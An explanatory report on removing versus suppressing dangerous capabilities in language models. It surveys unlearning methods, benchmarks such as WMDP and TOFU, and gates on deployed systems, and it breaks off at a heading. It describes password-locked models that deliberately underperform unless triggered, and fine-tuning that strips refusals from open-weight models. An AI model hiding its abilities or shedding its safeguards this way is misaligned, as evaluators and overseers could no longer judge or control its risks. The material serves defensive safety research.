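# Gating dangerous capabilities that cannot be trained out of a model

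## How models acquire dangerous abilities, and where developers can intervene

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous and varied body of writing, which gives it a broad range of abilities, from translation to programming to organic chemistry. Some of these abilities could also help someone do serious harm. A developer can try to remove such an ability from the model, or leave it in place and add a gate, which is a control outside the model's own knowledge that decides who may use the ability and for which requests. How much developers must rely on gates depends on how well removal works, which in turn depends on how models acquire the abilities.

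### Training and prompting

Today's language models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts these weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Large models have billions of weights. Nobody writes facts or skills into them by hand, and a skill generally isn't stored in one separate place, so an engineer cannot simply find what a model knows about anthrax and delete it.

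The exercise that drives most of the training is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm compares this forecast with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, for a passage of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token xₜ. A true token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum; one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Each training update shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. To write text of its own, the model picks a token from its forecast, appends it and repeats the process.

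Pretraining is the first and largest stage. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer who discovers an unwanted ability at the end of such a run would be reluctant to start again. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions or decline to.

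Post-training supplies those habits. Developers train the base model on sample answers, then reward outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. They also teach the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. A capability is something a model can do under the best available prompting or light further training, even if it doesn't normally do it. A propensity is what the model tends to do when someone asks in the ordinary way. A model that declines to explain how a nerve agent works has a propensity to refuse, but the refusal alone doesn't show whether it could give the explanation. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal training among the methods that restrict a model's outputs but leave the underlying capability intact.

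Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. It makes up much of post-training, but an outsider with sufficient access can also fine-tune a model. This doesn't require changing every weight. A low-rank adapter is a small add-on that is trained while the original weights stay frozen. For a layer whose weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Training changes only the 131,072 numbers in the thin grids, less than 1% of the layer's total. Many adapters can share one base model, which makes them easy to store and swap. Roland and colleagues caution that adapters may be too small to absorb as much as a model learns in pretraining.

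The prompt is the text that a model receives when someone uses it. It includes the user's request, any instructions from the developer, and any documents or search results that the surrounding software adds. The model's weights stay fixed while it responds, but it can still learn new tasks solely from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). New knowledge can therefore reach a model through its weights or its prompt, and a safeguard that blocks one route may leave the other open.

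### Why pretraining yields abilities nobody asked for

The loss averages prediction error over all the training text, with no term for usefulness or harm. To predict the next line of a program, a model has to learn the programming language. A grasp of laboratory procedure helps it predict the methods section of a virology paper, and a sense of how one person writes helps it predict a long series of that person's letters. The model learns all of this together, through a single objective, from whatever the text contains.

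A model can also acquire a skill without seeing examples of it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models on chess games without checks, so the models never saw a king under attack. They then showed these models the first check in games from outside the training set. The models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

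The rule itself was harder to learn indirectly. Marosi and Antal paired positions in which the same two moves swap legality, so the move that escapes check on one board leaves the king attacked on the other. Models that had never seen a check preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs at the smallest model size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93 to 97% for models with ordinary training. The missing part was small, since adapters of rank 4 or 16 were enough to add the skill to related chess models that had received no training signal for replies to check. Training the adapters took 1.3 to 7.4 times as much data as retraining every weight.

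Marosi and Antal found something similar with real code. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on web text filtered to contain only 3% of the usual share of documents about Rust, a programming language. It still predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, against 76% for an unfiltered model at a comparable stage of training, and 18% of the Rust functions it wrote compiled, against 45%. Some of this ability must come from the remaining Rust documents, and much of the rest presumably comes from other programming languages, which share a good deal with Rust. Chess and Rust are harmless stand-ins, so the experiments don't measure how much of a weapons-related skill a model would acquire this way, but they make it hard to believe that dangerous abilities come only from dangerous documents.

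Developers cannot easily predict what a model will learn from a given collection of text. Bengio and colleagues write that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers do not yet fully understand how these relate to the contents of training data. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), capabilities are hard to define, hard to tie to particular pieces of data and hard to remove without side effects. Many are also dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. Siddiqui and colleagues give the standard example of virology, which vaccine developers need and so does someone trying to synthesise a pathogen. Deleting virology from a model would take it away from both.

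### Four places to intervene

Siddiqui and colleagues sort the available controls into three layers: the data, the learning process and the deployed system. Developers can change the learning process during or after pretraining, and the timing greatly affects the cost and durability of the change. Treating these as separate stages gives developers four points at which to intervene.

Developers can intervene earliest in the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of a pretraining collection to build models that lack this knowledge and resist later attempts to train it in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes careful filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove once a model is public. But Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the filter has to catch nearly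 every document that contributes to the capability, and that if the capability emerges anyway, fixing it takes another expensive training run.

A developer can also keep the data and change the training updates. Roland and colleagues add small extra modules to a network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. A batch of virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in their test on realistic data). Virology knowledge therefore tends to collect in that module. After training, the developer can switch the module off, which leaves something close to a model that never saw the virology text, or keep it on for users with a legitimate need.

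After pretraining, developers work on the finished weights. They can use refusal training or unlearning, which covers any method meant to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or skills without retraining it from scratch. One line of this work uses extra training to suppress a model's abilities related to biological threats. This costs far less than a new pretraining run, and a developer can do it after finding the problem. However, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) states that further training can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining. Whether such a method has removed a capability or only suppressed it depends on how easily someone can restore it.

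The last place developers can intervene is the system around the deployed model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. Gates are part of this system. They include classifiers, which are smaller models that score text or internal activity for signs of misuse, and tiers of access for different kinds of user. In 2025 several developers released new models with additional filters on inputs and outputs because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This approach did not require them to show that the capability was gone, as long as they kept it from the wrong people.

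Developers currently intervene at some of these points more than others. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research organisation GovAI, lists five practices: filtering pretraining data, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before deployment. An evaluation doesn't protect anyone by itself, but developers can use its results to decide which of the other measures a model needs. The list has no separate heading for changing the updates during pretraining.

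### Access through an interface and access to the weights

Which of these safeguards an outsider can tamper with depends on how the developer releases the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from models no outsider can touch to models that anyone can download along with their code and data. The steps that matter most for misuse are these:

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls |
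|---|---|---|
| Hosted application | Type requests into a website or app | The model, its instructions, the filters and the user's account |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software, in large numbers | The model, the filters and the account |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Supply training examples that adapt the model | The servers, and so the chance to inspect the examples and filter the results |
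| Downloadable weights | Run, study, alter and redistribute the model | Licence terms, and little else |

Models in the upper three rows are closed, and those in the bottom row are open-weight. Open-weight is a looser term than open source, since many developers publish the weights but not the training code or data.

Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer runs, so the developer can log it, block it, close the account behind it and repair a faulty filter for all users at once. Someone who downloads an open-weight model builds the surrounding system and can leave the filters out. They can also fine-tune away the refusals on private hardware, where nobody is watching. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of its work on the biological-threat filter, concludes that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only where people can reach the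 model solely through interfaces that its developer monitors.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but downloaded copies stay in circulation, and the developer cannot force updates onto them. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers cannot revise training decisions after release, and versions of a model are difficult to trace once they have spread. If a closed model's weights were stolen, its developer would face the same problems, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

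There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals or law firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and groups with little money can adapt a model they could not afford to train, for instance to a minority language. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year at the end of 2025. A gate on a closed model may therefore hold back a capability only until an open-weight model catches up.

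### The hazards, and what gates would have to do

Four areas of misuse come up most often. In biology, people worry that a model could guide someone through making or modifying a pathogen. In a test reported in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Chemical weapons raise the same concern, but fewer evaluations have been published. In both fields, experts disagree about how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the physical work still protects the public. In cybersecurity, models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, and an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Impersonation requires no specialist knowledge, and criminals already use cloned voices to trick people into transferring money. In one study, listeners mistook the clone for the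 real speaker 80% of the time.

Some of these areas are easier to remove from a model than others. Advanced virology is a fairly compact subject with its own literature, so a developer can at least try to keep it out. The ability to find a flaw in a program is hard to separate from the ability to repair one, and a model that writes well can also impersonate someone in writing. Limits on what a model knows also fail if someone later adds dual-use knowledge through fine-tuning or during use, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body.

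If a developer cannot remove a dangerous ability from a closed model's weights, or keep it out, the surrounding system has to recognise dangerous requests among many ordinary ones and decide which users may have an answer. The developer of an open-weight model has no such system to rely on, and so has to decide before release whether the safeguards in the weights are enough.

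## What it means to remove a capability rather than suppress it

Whether the safeguards in a model's weights are enough depends on how easily someone could undo them, which an ordinary test doesn't measure. A model that fails every question on a dangerous subject may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but not show it. This section uses four terms to distinguish these cases, with a model's command of Korean as a harmless example.

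A model's capability is what it can do at its best, which may differ from its propensity, or what it ordinarily does. A base model given a single Korean sentence will probably continue the text in Korean, but it may translate the sentence correctly if the prompt begins with a few translated pairs. Such a model has the capability to translate without the propensity. Conversely, a small model may answer every question about Korean grammar but get most of them wrong.

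Suppressing a capability stops a model from showing it but leaves it easy to recover. For example, if a developer trains a model to reply that it knows no Korean whenever someone writes to it in Korean, its score on a Korean test falls to zero, but a short round of fine-tuning restores the score. A capability has been removed if regaining it takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A model whose Korean had been removed would need roughly as much Korean text to relearn the language as a model trained only on English would need to learn it. Both definitions depend on how much training recovery takes, so there is a range of cases in between.

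### The retraining standard

Much of the early work on unlearning used a stricter requirement. Its motive was privacy law, in particular the European right to have personal data erased. Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, whose effect the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should keep its performance. According to Liu (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, the aim is to make the unlearned model indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, express this as a distance between the two models' predictions on m test inputs:

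d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖²

Here θᵤ is the unlearned model, θᵣ is the retrained one, and Pred is a model's prediction for input xᵢ, as a list of numbers. The unlearned model meets the standard if d is at most a small tolerance ε.

Nobody can check this directly for a frontier model, because obtaining θᵣ would mean repeating the whole pretraining run. A developer who could afford that could release the retrained model instead. Training from scratch can be too expensive even at much smaller scales. *UNO* (2025), which tests unlearning in image generators, omits the comparison for one large image collection for this reason.

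Retraining also requires deciding which documents to leave out. This may be fairly clear for one person's records, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it isn't for a subject such as synthetic biology, because relevant information is scattered across many kinds of material. A narrow forget set misses some of that information, and a broad one removes a good deal of ordinary science. Each choice produces a different retrained model, and so a different target.

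The order of training is a further problem for this standard. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. The resulting models diverged, and their loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% depending on the order. The standard sets the same target for all of them because they were trained on the same data, so at least some must have missed it. Yu and colleagues also prove for a simple linear model that the gap between models trained in different orders grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. Their argument applies to methods that use only the forget set, and methods that also train on retained data might do better.

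Even a model that met the standard could still hold the capability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, pretrained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A randomly initialised model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The bilingual model's weights must therefore have kept something about Korean that could not be detected by comparing outputs.

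Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of a model's weights. Suppose an unlearning method U has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. The weights it produces should not have been predictably different had the true answer been 1949. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the weights before unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. In practice, they estimate this quantity by trying to recover the answers.

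### Two working measures

The results of such attempts can be expressed as two numbers. The recovered share is the part of the lost performance that comes back:

recovered share = (score after recovery − suppressed score) / (original score − suppressed score)

The relearning cost ratio compares the edited model with one that starts from nothing:

relearning cost ratio = training needed to restore the edited model / training needed to teach a model that never had the ability

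A ratio near 1 indicates removal, and a ratio near 0 indicates suppression. The invented figures below describe two edited models on a multiple-choice test of some skill. The recovery attempt is fine-tuning on 200 examples that aren't in the test.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 70% | 70% |
| Score after unlearning | 30% | 30% |
| Score after the recovery attempt | 60% | 32% |
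| **Recovered share** | **0.75** | **0.05** |
| Examples needed to reach 60% | 200 | 3,800 |
| Examples a model without the skill needs to reach 60% | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| **Relearning cost ratio** | **0.05** | **0.95** |

The two models have the same score after unlearning, so a developer who stopped testing there would think they were equally safe. Trying to recover the capability shows the difference between them.

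The recovered share is only meaningful if the recovery attempt doesn't teach the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger deal with this by splitting a set of unrelated facts in two, then fine-tuning the unlearned model on one part and testing it on the other, so any improvement has to come from what the weights already held. Their own measure divides the unlearned model's score after this retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. This controls for the retraining's effect on an unedited model, but it doesn't subtract the score a model gets by guessing. If Model A had stayed at 30% and the original model had reached 72%, their measure would be 0.42 even though Model A had recovered nothing.

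The recovered share is also less reliable when unlearning changes the score only slightly. If unlearning lowers a score from 70% to 66% and the recovery attempt raises it to 69%, the recovered share is again 0.75, but the gain is only three percentage points. Deeb and Roger estimate the uncertainty in their own accuracy figures at up to about five and a half points, so a gain this small could be noise.

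Researchers have long counted how much training a model needs to relearn what it lost. *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes one version, the Anamnesis Index, which allows a margin around the original accuracy instead of requiring an exact match. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline, since 200 examples might be a lot for one skill and very little for another. Researchers can supply a baseline by dividing by the amount of training a model without the skill needs to learn it, but they first have to train that model. For a frontier system, this is the same expense that rules out the retraining standard, so researchers can measure the ratio properly only on smaller models.

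A high ratio can also mislead. Some methods deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune, so relearning takes more training whether or not the knowledge is gone. The ratio can also be high for very easy skills. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules. They fine-tuned a model on text that used only half the rules, then measured how long it took to start using the others again. For the three higher levels, relearning was at first much faster than learning from scratch. The lowest level took longer to relearn than to learn, because a new model learns those rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned one first has to undo its suppression. The ratio for that level was above 1 even while the model still represented the rules internally. This comparison comes from a single training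 run, but it suggests that the ratio works best for skills that take a lot of training to learn.

### What a failed recovery attempt shows

A successful attempt to elicit a capability shows that the model already had it, as long as the attempt didn't teach it. A failed attempt shows much less, because capability refers to what the best available method can elicit, and a tester can only try some of the methods. If the best of five attempts brings a model to 45% on a test, 45% is a lower bound on its capability, and a sixth attempt might reach 65%.

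Better testing raises the bound. Lee and colleagues ran their relearning attempts at several learning rates (the size of each training update) and reported the strongest result at each point. Deeb and Roger overcame one defence against fine-tuning by searching widely over training settings, but they warn that their test could miss information if an unlearning method had hidden each fact in a separate part of the network. A claim that a capability is gone is therefore only as strong as the attempts made to recover it, and testers should publish what they tried.

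### Three hard cases

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with a deliberately hidden ability. They fine-tuned each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming test, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote code about as badly as one with 1 billion unless the password appeared.

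An evaluator without the password would see only the weak answers. Greenblatt and colleagues say that such a model possesses the ability but doesn't exhibit it. They count a model as possessing an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French-English dictionary isn't, because the prompt then supplies the ability itself. Their definition is narrower than the one used here, which also counts abilities that light further training brings out. It suits a closed model that outsiders can only prompt, while the wider definition suits a model they can fine-tune.

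Password-locking counts as suppression on either definition, and fine-tuning without the password undid it with little data. On tasks with long written answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred. Fine-tuning on one subject also tended to unlock others, even some locked with different passwords. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the total was still small.

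Other attempts on the same models fell short. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the hidden level, no matter how many demonstrations were used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, worked poorly in mathematics because the locked model produced too few to reward. An evaluator who had tried nothing else would have underestimated the model. These were small models with an artificial lock, and Greenblatt and colleagues caution that abilities hidden for natural reasons may be harder to bring out.

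Bogen and colleagues note that someone with a high-school chemistry curriculum can derive the formulas of toxic molecules. If a developer retrains a model without any document that contains one such formula, the new model meets the retraining standard by definition, but it may still be able to derive the formula from general chemistry. The relearning cost ratio won't reveal this if the comparison model was simply trained without those documents, because that model can derive the formula too. A fair comparison would need a model that also lacked the chemistry. Developers should therefore report the score itself alongside the ratio.

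Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, explain the difficulty by distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. Knowledge is often fairly local, like a single fact, whereas a capability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together. A model that no longer knows a particular security exploit might rebuild it from basic programming concepts. Deeb and Roger's definition avoids this problem by covering only facts that are practically impossible to guess, and they acknowledge that their test cannot assess whether a model has unlearned a broad skill such as coding.

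A model that refuses to give a fact may still use it. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues pretrained a small model on text that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English only. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth training step. The fine-tuning had only suppressed French at that point, since the model could still use French sentences in its prompt to predict the English that followed, and it recovered its French immediately when trained on French again. After roughly a hundred steps, the fine-tuning started to remove French. The model's internal representation of the language began to break down, and relearning it became much harder.

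### Whether removal is the right goal

Bogen and colleagues think that removal, which they define as retraining without certain data or some approximation of that, is often the wrong aim for generative models. They argue that it works on discrete items in a dataset, but that dangerous knowledge is often a pattern the model has learned across many harmless documents. Deleting items also doesn't control the model's output. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, because the data included people's own photographs of the character.

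Bogen and colleagues add that users can supply missing information in the prompt, and that the harm depends partly on what the user already knows. Someone who has a recipe for a toxic molecule may only need a model to explain a difficult step. They conclude that the real aim is often to prevent certain outputs, which makes suppression the more relevant goal. They recommend that regulators ask for reasonable efforts and not expect a general-purpose model that can do "everything but X".

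Defenders of unlearning reply that suppression is hard to verify. Deeb and Roger concede that removal is more than safety requires, since a model would be safe enough if nobody could get at the information. But nobody can try every jailbreak, so developers tend to overestimate how well suppression holds, whereas information removed from the weights is safe even from jailbreaks no one has thought of yet. Lee and colleagues define the target differently, using a forget set of examples that demonstrate the unwanted capability but need not match specific documents in the training data. Their experiments with freshly initialised models suggest that a capability defined this way can be removed, although their method requires training a new network.

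The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Bogen and colleagues make a strong case that deleting data won't guarantee safe outputs, but making a capability hard to regain may still be useful. Barez and colleagues are somewhere in between. They consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning and warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. Removal also matters more when the weights are released, because, as Bogen and colleagues acknowledge, an open-weight model cannot carry output filters with it.

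## Unlearning methods and what their benchmarks measure

Most unlearning methods edit a finished model using a forget set and a retain set. The simplest approach makes the model less likely to produce the text in the forget set. Others scramble the model's internal activity when it processes text like that, and some recent ones don't change the weights.

### Gradient ascent

Pretraining lowers the loss on a text, so an obvious way to undo it is to raise the loss again. Gradient ascent runs the usual training algorithm on the forget set with the sign reversed. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, write the quantity to minimise as

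L_forget = E[log p(x)]

where x is a text from the forget set, p(x) is the probability the model gives it, and E is the average over the set.

This quantity has no lower limit. Cutting a token's probability from one in a hundred to one in a million raises its ordinary loss from 4.6 to 13.8, and the algorithm can go on pushing long after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. The same weights also handle ordinary language, so the damage spreads. Researchers therefore add a second term, usually normal training on the retain set, and minimise a weighted sum:

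L = λ L_forget + (1 − λ) L_retain

A larger λ favours forgetting. Even with the retain term, gradient ascent can leave a model useless.

### RMU and circuit breaking

As a text passes through a network, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and hands it to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes these activations instead of the final predictions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method. They keep a frozen copy of the original model, choose one layer, and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. They then train the model on two penalties:

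L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α L_retain

Here h(t) is the edited model's activation for token t, h₀(t) is the frozen copy's, c sets how large the target is, and α sets the weight on retention. The first penalty pushes the activations for hazardous text towards c·u, which has no meaning, so the later layers receive a strong signal they can't use. The second keeps the activations for harmless text close to the frozen copy's. Li and colleagues found that they needed to update the weights of only three layers.

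RMU's forget sets were biology papers and passages from software repositories. Its retain set was general encyclopaedia text, because RMU worked better when the two sets were clearly different. As a result, nothing in the training protected harmless knowledge closely related to the dangerous subjects. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reprints the scores for Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. College biology fell only from 68% to 63%, but virology fell from 52% to 26%, about the level of guessing, and computer security fell from 65% to 45%.

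Circuit breaking also has one objective for harmful text and one for benign text. As O'Brien and colleagues describe it, the developer trains low-rank adapters at several layers to preserve the original activations on benign text and to turn the activations on harmful text at right angles to the originals. This is meant to erase any information that could be read along the old direction. RMU moves the activations for all hazardous text to one chosen point, while circuit breaking only requires them to leave their old direction. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to resist changes to its activations that are chosen to bring back the unwanted output. Fine-tuning can reverse all of these edits.

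### Methods from 2026

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method sorts the forget set into topics and records the model's average activation for each. A small separate program then measures how closely each user request resembles each topic. If no topic is close enough, the model runs as normal. Otherwise, the software takes the matching topic's direction and removes whatever it shares with the retain set. It subtracts what remains from the activations at one layer, then rescales the result to the activations' original length. Adding a new topic takes minutes and requires no training.

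Sasaki and colleagues reverse the usual unlearning task by specifying only what to keep. They train the model to treat every next token as equally likely on text it generates itself, while also training it normally on medical or mathematical instructions. Everything outside the chosen field degrades, whether harmful or not, so the method suits a medical assistant but not a general-purpose model.

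*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model's own false statements. The method finds claims that trusted documents don't support, traces them to a small share of the network's units, and reduces their influence.

### Three benchmarks

WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which specialists wrote at a cost of over $200,000. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. They also withheld 122 sensitive biology questions. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, which supports using the public set as a proxy for the sensitive one.

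Researchers score a model by checking which of the four answer letters it assigns the highest probability. An unlearning method succeeds if accuracy on WMDP falls to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while the score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, stays the same. Li and colleagues applied RMU only to biology and cybersecurity because they weren't sure that unlearning chemistry was worth the loss of general ability.

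*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can forget particular people. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, researchers know exactly where the model learned about them and can train a comparison model that never did with little compute.

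The main measure of forgetting starts from a truth ratio for each question:

R = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased right answer

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. The paraphrase matters because the model may have memorised the exact wording it saw in training. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.10 on average (invented figures), R is 0.25 and the model clearly favours the truth. A model that has never heard of the author has little reason to prefer either, so R should be closer to 1. Researchers then compare the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the comparison model in a statistical test. The p-value of this test is the forget quality, and a value above 0.05 counts as indistinguishable. A separate score, model utility, covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general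 facts.

MUSE tests unlearning on real news articles and books. It compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. It measures whether the unlearned model can reproduce passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about their content, whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data, and how well the model works otherwise. Success means matching the retrained model's score on each measure, and that score may be well above zero.

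### What the methods score

On WMDP, a few methods now come close to the ideal result. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning.

| Method and model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B (Li and colleagues) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| RMU, Yi-34B (Li and colleagues) | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| RMU, Mixtral-8x7B (Li and colleagues) | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
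| Gated redirection, Zephyr-7B (Turani and colleagues) | not reported | 43.1 → 26.5 | 58.9 → 58.1 |

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes another method that scores below RMU on both hazard tests, with slightly higher MMLU scores, on Zephyr-7B and a smaller model. The earlier methods that Li and colleagues tried did far worse. One reduced the WMDP-Bio score only from 63.7% to 59.5%, and the MMLU score fell by 13 points. All of these results come from small or old models, and even the 2026 papers use Zephyr-7B, which dates from 2023.

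TOFU has proved harder. None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tested in 2024 forgot effectively. Later that year, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% split, and found that on the larger splits competing methods mostly answered questions about the forgotten authors with nonsense. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent with a retain term kept a model utility of about 0.65 on the 1% split. On the 5% split, utility fell to zero for both versions they tried, while their own method kept 0.61. One of the two versions still scored 0.56 on the 10% split, so the collapse is hard to predict.

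Combining utility and forgetting into one score can hide a collapse in utility. Zhang and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, so a gradient-ascent model with a utility of zero and a forgetting score of 0.93 still gets 0.47. Turani and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either score is zero.

### Why a score near chance doesn't establish removal

The model with the lowest WMDP-Cyber score in the table has lost no knowledge. Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content stays in the weights and that anyone who deletes the stored directions gets the original model back. The method is clearly suppression, because recovery requires no training. They recommend it for closed models, where it works much like a gate.

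The same method can also pass TOFU's stricter test. On the 1% split, it reached a forget quality of 0.77 with the smallest Llama model, well above the 0.05 threshold. The test detects plain refusals. When Turani and colleagues replaced the redirection with an instruction to refuse, forget quality fell to 0.003 because the model still assigned high probability to the right answers. But the test only compares outputs, and a model that hides its knowledge well enough can produce outputs like those of a model that never had it. The test is also weak on small samples. The 1% split has only 40 questions, and on the 5% split, which has 200, the same method failed with a forget quality of 0.0014.

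Besides measuring test scores, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answer off the activations of models edited with RMU. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, whichever layer they used. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answers to two questions. It succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, while a model edited with an early version of RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500. These results are better evidence of removal than a test score, but a model that had never learned some virology would probably give a fluent wrong answer. The gibberish suggests that RMU breaks the model's processing whenever the subject comes up.

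#### Shortcuts and the score of an ignorant model

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the answer options without the questions. At least one of them was trained only on data from before WMDP's release, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

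A high score can therefore overstate a model's knowledge, and 25% is the wrong target for a model with no knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which saw little relevant text in pretraining, still scored 40% and 41% on the full question set. RMU lowers Zephyr-7B's score to 31%. The comparison is rough because these are different models and the filter may have missed some documents. But an edited model that scores below one without the relevant knowledge has probably lost more than facts, such as the ability to read the question and weigh the options.

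Turani and colleagues' results on MUSE show the same overshoot against a proper reference. The model retrained without the news articles still scored 33.1 on questions about their content, perhaps because other articles covered the same events. Gated redirection lowered this score to 0.7, although it closely matched the retrained model on word-for-word copying and general performance. On MUSE's books dataset, every gradient-based method reduced both copying and knowledge to zero and general performance to 52.7 or less, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model.

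#### Trigger words and filters

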